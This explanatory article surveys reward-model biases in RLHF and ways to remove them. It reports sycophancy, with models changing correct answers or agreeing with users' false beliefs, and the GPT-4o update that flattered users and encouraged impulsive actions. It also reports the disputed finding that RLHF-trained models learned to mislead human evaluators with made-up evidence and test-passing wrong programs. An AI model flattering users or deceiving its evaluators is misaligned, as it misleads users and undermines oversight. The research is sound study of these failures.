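Reward models have a similar preference even when only the stated confidence changes. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line with a confidence score out of 10 to responses from RewardBench. Each response appeared once with a random score from 7 to 10 and once with a random score from 0 to 3. ArmoRM consistently gave the high-confidence version the higher reward, whether the benchmark marked the response as preferred or rejected. So did Tulu-2-DPO-7B, whose reward comes from its own probabilities.

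When asked how sure they were of their answers to multiple-choice questions, the models examined used much of the confidence scale before RLHF but mostly chose scores near the top after it. In the main experiments, ordinary RLHF generally made answers more accurate but made the models' stated confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first trains the reward model further on pairs of identical responses, teaching it to prefer high confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during reinforcement learning:

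reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response without its confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is an interaction term like t·c, with "scored above average" standing in for "correct". Full confidence doubles the distance between a response's score and the average, while zero confidence sets every score to m. For example, if m is 1, a good response with r = 2 scores 3 with full confidence, a bad response with r = 0 scores −1 with full confidence, and both score 1 with zero confidence. This is the ideal order, except that the two hedged answers tie.

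Both repairs reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, the first reduced Llama's gap by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But neither repair uses data on whether answers are correct. If raters chose a persuasive wrong answer, the first repair trains the reward model to prefer that answer with high confidence. Another weakness is that the formula's reward changes linearly with s. A policy gets the most reward by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and zero confidence otherwise, so it has no incentive to report that it is 70% sure.

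### Hedged answers lose to wrong ones

A number at the end of a response is unusual, so Fein and colleagues also tested hedging in ordinary words. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and a mixture of reasoning tasks. The reward models were the same five used in the test of padded mathematical solutions.

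| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly (range over four benchmarks) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 |

Overall, all five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which is the reverse of the ideal order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged correct answer to the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

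On mathematics questions where the four recent reward models had ranked the answers wrongly, they still scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time. A reward model might reasonably penalize hedging only on questions it can answer, but these models did not make that distinction.

AllenAI-Llama-8B behaved differently on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. It scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the plain version 62.6% of the time. For correct answers, it scored the plain version higher 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers to the question correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly. A reward model can therefore learn something like the interaction, at least for one kind of question.

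These results depend on the wording. In another test, Fein and colleagues ended answers with "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and measured whether each reward model scored higher confidence more favourably on questions it could answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest of the five, and 0.00 for DeBERTa. Yet Skywork-Llama-8B rarely scored a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one. It seems to treat confidence labels and hedging phrases as different features, so a developer who tests for one may miss a problem with the other.

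### What preference data reward

Preference data have been the main suspected cause of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five chatbots of the time changed correct answers when challenged and praised a text more if the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer.

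To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues went back to weights on a list of named features. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison φᵢ was −1, 0 or 1, and they fitted a weight αᵢ for each feature:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

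This is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, in which a language model measures features that a person chose. It predicted 71.3% of the labels on new pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. On this data set, the larger model's unnamed features predicted the labels only slightly better than the 23 named ones.

With the other features held equal, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Matching those beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though it did not always rank first. Raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points. However, matching the user's beliefs is a fault only if those beliefs are wrong, and the regression did not separate right beliefs from wrong ones.

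*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. A language model classified each user's claim as valid or invalid and scored how strongly each response supported it. Its labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test responses. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

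| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery. But the Arena result for moral claims is a serious exception, because voters favoured agreement most when the user was in the wrong. This may be because Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to record diverse values. The comparison doesn't test that explanation or control for length or friendliness, which Sharma and colleagues tried to do in their regression.

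Even labels that rightly favor agreement can train a reward model to prefer agreement over truth. Suppose that 100 pairs each contain one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The user is right in 80 of them, and the rater picks the agreeing response each time. In the other 20, the rater notices the user's mistake half the time and picks the disagreeing response. A reward model that always prefers agreement then matches 90 labels, as does one that always prefers the truth. Agreement is usually much easier to detect than truth, so training may well produce a model that prefers agreement.

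### Reward models that follow the user

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. A persuasive response that agreed with the user scored higher than a simple correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing response, which was the best of 4,096 attempts according to an earlier reward model, while the correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

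Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief, so flattery cannot explain their errors. More labels from similar workers would not fully solve the problem.

The reward model could identify truthful responses better than its ordinary scores showed. Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same model selected truthful responses more often.

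Best-of-n sampling with the original reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

Newer reward models still favor answers that agree with mistaken users. Fein and colleagues first found the questions on which each reward model scored the correct option highest, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt.

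| Reward model | Agreed when the user suggested a wrong answer | Agreed when the user suggested the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The models had already ranked the correct answer first, so the first column should be zero, and lack of knowledge can't explain these errors. DeBERTa agreed with wrong suggestions about as often as with correct ones, while the other models distinguished between them.

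Following the user can also help. When AllenAI-Llama-8B had answered a mathematics question wrongly by itself, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 96.3% of the time, compared with 35.3% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. But when it had answered correctly, a wrong suggestion misled it 75.6% of the time, compared with 25.2% for Skywork. A reward model that gives more weight to the user will do better when the user knows more and worse when the user knows less. A simple penalty on agreement is therefore a poor fix. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with agreement from the hidden states, they could not reduce harmful agreement without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

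### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

If reward models favour answers that sound right, training against them might produce mistakes that people find harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and the programmers among them could run their own tests.

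| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

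Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more believable made-up evidence, such as statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

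The size and even the existence of this effect are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR's blog, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their counter-evidence partial but think the bugs are enough to put the conclusions in doubt.

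The human judgments may still accurately record how people responded to those models. But if the bugs created the incentive to mislead, the rise from 46.7% to 70.2% is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result was further from ordinary practice to begin with, because its reward came from two simple tests instead of a model of human preferences. Hosking and colleagues' finding that people miss errors in assertive answers does not depend on this dispute.

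### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The company described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

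According to the May account, the update added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changed how the model used memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI was less certain about the cause than about what it had changed. The company believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had probably added to the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account reports an experiment that trained the model with and without the new signal, so OpenAI did not establish how much the ratings contributed.

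The explanation is plausible given how rewards combine. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 points below a correction, while user ratings score it 1 point above. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, agreement scores 0.2 points below correction overall (0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2). If its weight falls to 60%, agreement scores 0.1 points above. Under the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived, light training would then make agreement more common instead of less, although neither reward had changed. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

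The role of memory is also uncertain. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile right before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. This makes an effect of memory more plausible, but the experiment did not recreate the April update.

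OpenAI's tests before the release had not detected the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting one that pleases them too much, because pleasing them improves its results.

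After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. It would now treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the user comparisons looked good.

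## Removing a known bias from a reward model

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long or confident answers can correct for this in the score, the reward head, the training objective, or the hidden state of the finished model. Each repair can weaken the bias. It is harder to show that a policy trained on the repaired reward gets better, because the policy may exploit a different flaw.

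### Charging for length

The simplest repair subtracts a fixed charge for every token:

r′ = r − λ · (number of tokens)

A per-token penalty requires no retraining of the reward model, but it penalizes a necessary step in a proof as much as padding. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per token while training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83.9% for their baseline. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it scored 65.1%, compared with 72.3%. With a different starting policy, however, the same penalty slightly raised the average over nine benchmarks.

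A more careful version estimates the length penalty from data. A calibration method by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward usually varies with length and subtracts that trend. When Fein and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 with responses to all prompts pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The method removed the trend across prompts but left the trend within prompts, which is the one training can exploit. When AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the best of 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, calibration lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

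### Keeping length out of the quality score

Other repairs change how the reward model learns. Yang, Yang and colleagues describe ODIN, a 2024 method that splits the reward head into a quality head and a length head. Both heads use the same hidden state, and their scores are added during preference training, so the length head can capture the part of the labels that length explains. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

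To stop the quality head from learning length too, ODIN and several related methods penalise the correlation between score and length. Li, Cheng and colleagues point out that this detects only linear relationships. For example, if answers of 100, 200 and 300 words score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though length completely determines the score.

Their own method, DIR, limits the information about length in the hidden states. It works on one batch of preference pairs at a time:

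1. Label each pair by whether the chosen response is the longer one.
2. Train a small classifier to predict this label from the difference between the two hidden states, h_chosen − h_rejected.
3. Update the reward model to lower the usual preference loss plus λ times a leakage term. The leakage term measures how much better the classifier predicts a pair's own label than labels taken from the whole batch.
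4. Move to the next batch and update the classifier again, so that it keeps up with the changing hidden states.

Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs, and the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The leakage is log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) = 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the leakage is zero. The reward head computes its scores from the hidden states, so if the difference between two responses' hidden states contains no information about which is longer, the difference between their scores doesn't either. However, a small classifier may miss information that is still there, so a measured leakage of zero doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone.

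The measured effect on length was modest. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468. This was the lowest of the methods compared, though raw correlations overstate the bias. The policy trained on the repaired reward wrote 679 tokens on average on a chat benchmark, down from 754. It scored an average of 3.4 points above the baseline on nine other benchmarks, but about three-quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. With a second starting policy, the gain was about as large and much more evenly spread.

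DIR worked better on formatting. Li, Cheng and colleagues added misleading pairs to the training data that always favoured bold text or lists. An ordinary reward model then chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list 92.5%, while DIR reduced both figures to about 52%. Accuracy rose on three parts of a reward-model benchmark and fell on the fourth, from 98.3% to 93.0%.

### Training without naming the bias

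DIR needs a label for the unwanted property. Yang, Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement with CausalRM, which divides the information in the hidden state between two shorter vectors, one for the causes of human preference and one for everything else. The reward head receives only the causal vector. A second network reconstructs the original hidden state from both vectors, which discourages the model from discarding information. A third network is trained to predict the preference labels from the non-causal vector, while that vector is trained to make the prediction fail. A further penalty limits how much information the causal vector can carry.

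One test of CausalRM added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in a dialogue data set and 20% of the rejected ones, then added it at random to test responses. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. On mathematics, CausalRM's average score hardly changed with solution length.

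It is not obvious why the method produces these good results. The training objective treats a property as non-causal if it doesn't help to predict the labels, but a spurious feature does help to predict them, by definition. If preferred answers tend to be longer, the third network can use length, so training should push length out of the non-causal vector and into the one that determines the reward. The limit on information may favour broader signals of quality over a fixed phrase, but the labels don't show which predictive properties are causes. Developers also still have to choose which biases to test for, even though they don't have to specify any for training. The tests show that CausalRM resists length and one opening phrase, so a developer worried about jargon would have to test for that separately.

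### Editing the hidden state of a finished model

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model after training, using texts that have a property and matching texts that lack it. When the property is length, they use padded and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems.

1. Run both sets of texts through the reward model and record the final hidden state h of each text.
2. Average the hidden states of each set and subtract the concise average from the padded one.
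3. Rescale the difference to a vector of size 1. This is the linear probe, p.
4. For every new text, replace h with h − (p·h)p before the reward head reads it.

The number p·h measures how far the hidden state extends in the direction p. The last step sets that component to zero and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. With a linear reward head, the edited score is

r′ = w·(h − (p·h)p) + b = (w − (w·p)p)·h + b

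So the edit has the same effect as permanently subtracting the part of the head's weights w that points along p, and the base model doesn't change.

In the earlier example with w = (1, 2, 0.5), the first entry of the hidden state tracked correctness and the second tracked length. The short, mostly right Response A had a 0.27 chance of beating the long, mostly wrong Response B. If the padded texts average (0.5, 0.9, 0.3) and the concise ones average (0.5, 0.1, 0.3), their difference is (0, 0.8, 0), which gives p = (0, 1, 0) and edited weights of (1, 0, 0.5). Response A now scores 0.95 and Response B scores 0.35, so A's chance of winning rises to 0.65.

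This method depends on the padded and concise texts being well matched in everything but length. If the padded texts were also more often correct, their average might be (0.8, 0.9, 0.3) against (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) for the concise ones. Then p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the edited weights are w − 2.2p = (−0.32, 0.24, 0.5). The edited reward penalises correctness and still favours length.

The table shows how often each of Fein and colleagues' reward models preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one.

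| Reward model | Concise correct solution, after the edit | Padded correct solution, before | Padded correct solution, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The edit weakened both DeBERTa's bias toward padded solutions and the newer models' bias against them. It barely changed accuracy on concise solutions, except in DeBERTa, where accuracy fell by 3.7 points. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the accuracy gap between concise and padded solutions shrank from 25 points to about 6. DeBERTa ended up slightly below chance on both kinds of solution, because its apparent skill on padded ones had come entirely from their length, and removing a bias can't give a reward model knowledge it lacks.

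For everyday requests, Fein and colleagues built new probes from AlpacaEval by contrasting the two longest with the two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. These texts are less well matched, since the longest responses may also contain more information. On 512 other prompts, editing the reward models reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the edited version picked better responses than the original, according to an automatic judge that adjusts for length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the edited version's choices won 46.2% of the time.

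Correctness improved only slightly. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, and none of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the spread among the leaderboard's top five models. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, while the two larger Skywork models lost no accuracy.

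### Hedging, confidence and agreement

Fein and colleagues used the same method to remove the direction that separates hedged answers from plain ones. This reduced the average accuracy lost by hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero.

After the edit, the rankings were closer to the ideal order. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 65.4% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of those it ranked wrongly. Before the edit, both figures were above 98%. The hidden state therefore already contained some of the interaction between correctness and confidence that a good reward needs, but a general penalty on hedging had obscured it.

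Results for confidence labels were less predictable. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for "confidence: low", "medium" and "high", and multiplied the subtracted part by a factor α to vary the strength of the edit. The table gives the rank correlation between the confidence label that a reward model preferred and whether it picked the correct answer.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
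|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Removing the component at full strength more than doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half in both Llama-based models. In those two, the confidence directions evidently carried useful information as well as bias. An α of 1.5 reverses the component instead of removing it. The best strength differs between models, so a developer needs questions with known answers to choose it.

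The method worked poorly on the bias toward agreeing with the user. The probe contrasted answers that accepted the user's suggestion with answers that didn't. Removing it from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on a set of reasoning tasks from 36.5% to 16.0%. But among questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also cut the share on which a correct suggestion helped, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, the same edit to AllenAI-Llama-8B raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut the share of initially wrong answers that correct suggestions helped fix from 96.3% to 27.6%.

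A further test helps explain this. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The classifiers separated long solutions from concise ones with scores between 0.84 and 1.00. After they removed one direction, the score for AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped to 0.51, so that direction held nearly all the linear information about length. But even before any removal, the classifiers scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with right claims from agreement with wrong ones. Removing a direction would remove both kinds of agreement if both lie along it.

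### When one bias replaces another

Removing a bias from a reward model can still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the projection study, call one form of this problem "reward bias substitution". Spurious features tend to correlate with quality and with each other, so when a developer stops the reward from depending on one of them, training may push the policy towards another.

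To demonstrate this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
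| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have judged the repair a success. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which rules out reinforcement learning itself as the cause.

The experiment is better evidence of harm than of the proposed mechanism. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models favour the resulting more confident answers. This is plausible, but confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. Shorter answers might also be less accurate for other reasons, such as leaving out intermediate steps. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and a crude penalty, so it doesn't show that projection or DIR would have the same effect.

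Length is tied to sycophancy as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Favouring short answers could therefore favour sycophantic ones. In their training runs, however, the length penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

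### Why a fixed test set cannot tell removal from relocation

Most tests of a repair use a fixed collection of responses. They can show that the edited score no longer depends on length in that collection. But a policy trained on the edited reward writes new responses, and how their other features change depends on how those features correlate in the policy's own writing.

Removing length from a reward model's score also changes how training affects features correlated with length. Suppose the score is length + confidence + quality, and the true reward is quality alone. In the starting policy's responses, all three features are normally distributed with variance 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Under ideal training with KL penalty β, the length term raises average length by 1/β and shifts the average of any feature whose correlation with length is ρ by ρ/β. Removing length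 from the score undoes both shifts, so the correlated feature's average changes by −ρ/β.

The table applies the same repair to four starting policies, with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better, but more confident |
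| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the policy's longer answers are better and less confident, so removing the reward for length lowers quality and raises confidence. But the test-set scores are the same in every row, because every row uses the same reward model, repair and test set.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this. For any fixed β, there are four starting policies for which every test-set score is identical, even though the same repair leads to these four different outcomes. The result covers any score computed from the original reward, the repaired reward, the listed features and even the true reward of each test response, so better labels on the test set don't help.

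The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal policy for a single exchange between user and model. It also requires that rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's responses, that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. It is an existence result, so it shows that a test-set score cannot guarantee success, but not how often good scores are misleading. The proof also relies on a test set that doesn't come from the starting policy, as is usual for public benchmarks. A large enough sample of the starting policy's responses would reveal the correlations in the table, though perhaps not those among the rare responses that strong training favours.

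In one comparison by Yang, Yang and colleagues, two reward models with similar accuracy on fixed pairs produced policies that performed very differently. InfoRM, an earlier repair that compresses the hidden state to filter out irrelevant information, ranked 66.1% of mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. The policy trained on the ordinary reward then solved 67.8% of problems, while the one trained on InfoRM's reward solved 48.0%, down from 66.9% before training.

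Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish that its repair had succeeded, though some of the repairs may have worked. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. One of the two is Fein and colleagues' projection, which is included because of its result on AllenAI-Llama-8B. Another 12 tested the optimised policy and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward on a policy's outputs. None of the 30 measured the optimised policy's confidence, which rose in the training experiment.

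### Measuring the optimised policy

As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose using the reward model for training or selection before and after the repair, then comparing the outputs. They state in a second theorem that the true reward and the averages of all the listed spurious features on these outputs are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. This is nearly true by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes. The definitions are also strict, because any change in another spurious feature, even a desirable decrease, counts as redirection.

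They recommend a short run of reinforcement learning or best-of-n with at least two starting policies from different model families. The developer should report correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Correctness takes the most work to measure, because either somebody has to judge the new responses or the questions need answers that a program can check.

They also recommend reporting the scale of the rewards, which accuracy does not measure. In Fein and colleagues' data, the edit for hedging in one Skywork model shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed. If the gaps shrink in the same proportion everywhere, training on the edited reward at the same β is like training on the original with β about four times as large. The policy would stay closer to its starting point,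 and a developer could mistake the effect of this weaker training for the removal of a bias.

Even a thorough check covers only the features that someone chose to measure, and most of the repairs have the same limit. A length penalty needs a token count, DIR needs a label for each pair, and projection needs examples with and without the property. CausalRM can be trained without choosing a feature, but testing it still requires choosing one.

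A developer who repairs a reward model must therefore write a list, as Abbeel and Ng did. They had to list everything that should count towards the reward, whereas the developer lists things that should not count, or should count less. This list is easier to write, because it can start from faults that people have already seen in a model's answers, and a few hundred contrasting examples can replace a formula for each property. But it can also be incomplete. The driving algorithm could not learn to avoid pedestrians when no feature described them, and a reward model repaired for length, hedging and formatting can still reward jargon if nobody has thought to look for it.

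## Reward models with named features and written criteria

A developer can return to listing the features that should count, instead of removing unwanted ones one at a time. In Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, a designer chose the features, a simulator measured them and an expert's demonstrations set the weights. Some newer reward models for text also put weights on features that a person can read, but the features are chosen and measured differently. Some of these models use features that are found inside the language model and named afterwards, while others start from written criteria and use a language model to score a response on each one.

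### Sparse features inside the model

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes a design called SARM, which replaces the upper half of the base model with a sparse autoencoder.

1. Run 50 million text sequences through a Llama 3 model and record the hidden state at the end of each sentence, halfway up the network.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild these hidden states from a few active features. For the three-billion-parameter Llama, it has 49,152 features, and at most 144 are active at once.
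3. Discard the layers above, freeze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and train the lower layers and a linear reward head on preference pairs.
4. Collect passages that activate each feature and have GPT-4o describe what they have in common.

The score is r = Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older eight-billion-parameter Skywork model. A reward model with readable features can therefore be competitive, although Malik and colleagues list a newer eight-billion-parameter Skywork model at 84.1. The study did not include an ordinary reward head trained on the same layer and pairs, so it doesn't show how much the sparse features raise or lower accuracy.

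The labels are less reliable than the scores. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but its three sample passages include a stock offer to answer further questions. A sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Readers can't tell whether the weight on "ethical considerations" rewards ethical reasoning or a polite ending. According to the paper, nothing guarantees that the features match the concepts people want.

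A developer can also apply a sparse autoencoder to a finished reward model, but Nadaf notes that the features then don't fully explain the score, because the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the hidden state perfectly. SARM avoids this problem by computing the score from the features alone. The drawback is that anything the autoencoder loses can no longer affect the reward.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the base model frozen and used an existing autoencoder. They counted how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected responses, then selected the 128 most skewed towards each group. Their reward model measures how far the hidden state extends along the directions of these 256 features and passes the results to a small neural network. Because this network can combine the directions in complicated ways, no single weight shows how much a feature contributes to the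 reward. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on three sets of preference pairs, with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial requests | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions came within three points of the selected ones, so high accuracy is little evidence that the selected features are the ones people care about. When the reward model filtered training data that a policy had written, using the selected directions instead of the whole hidden state produced slightly better policies, which scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. Liu and colleagues think the sparse directions change less between the original data and the policy's own text.

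Sparse features can still help diagnose what preference training rewards. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to fit preference pairs by strengthening or weakening the sparse features of a frozen Gemma 2 model. They then switched off its changes to different groups of features. The average style feature, such as one for list formatting, contributed about 37 times as much to the fit as the average feature concerning honesty, safety or ethics in the two-billion-parameter model, and nearly six times as much in the nine-billion-parameter model.

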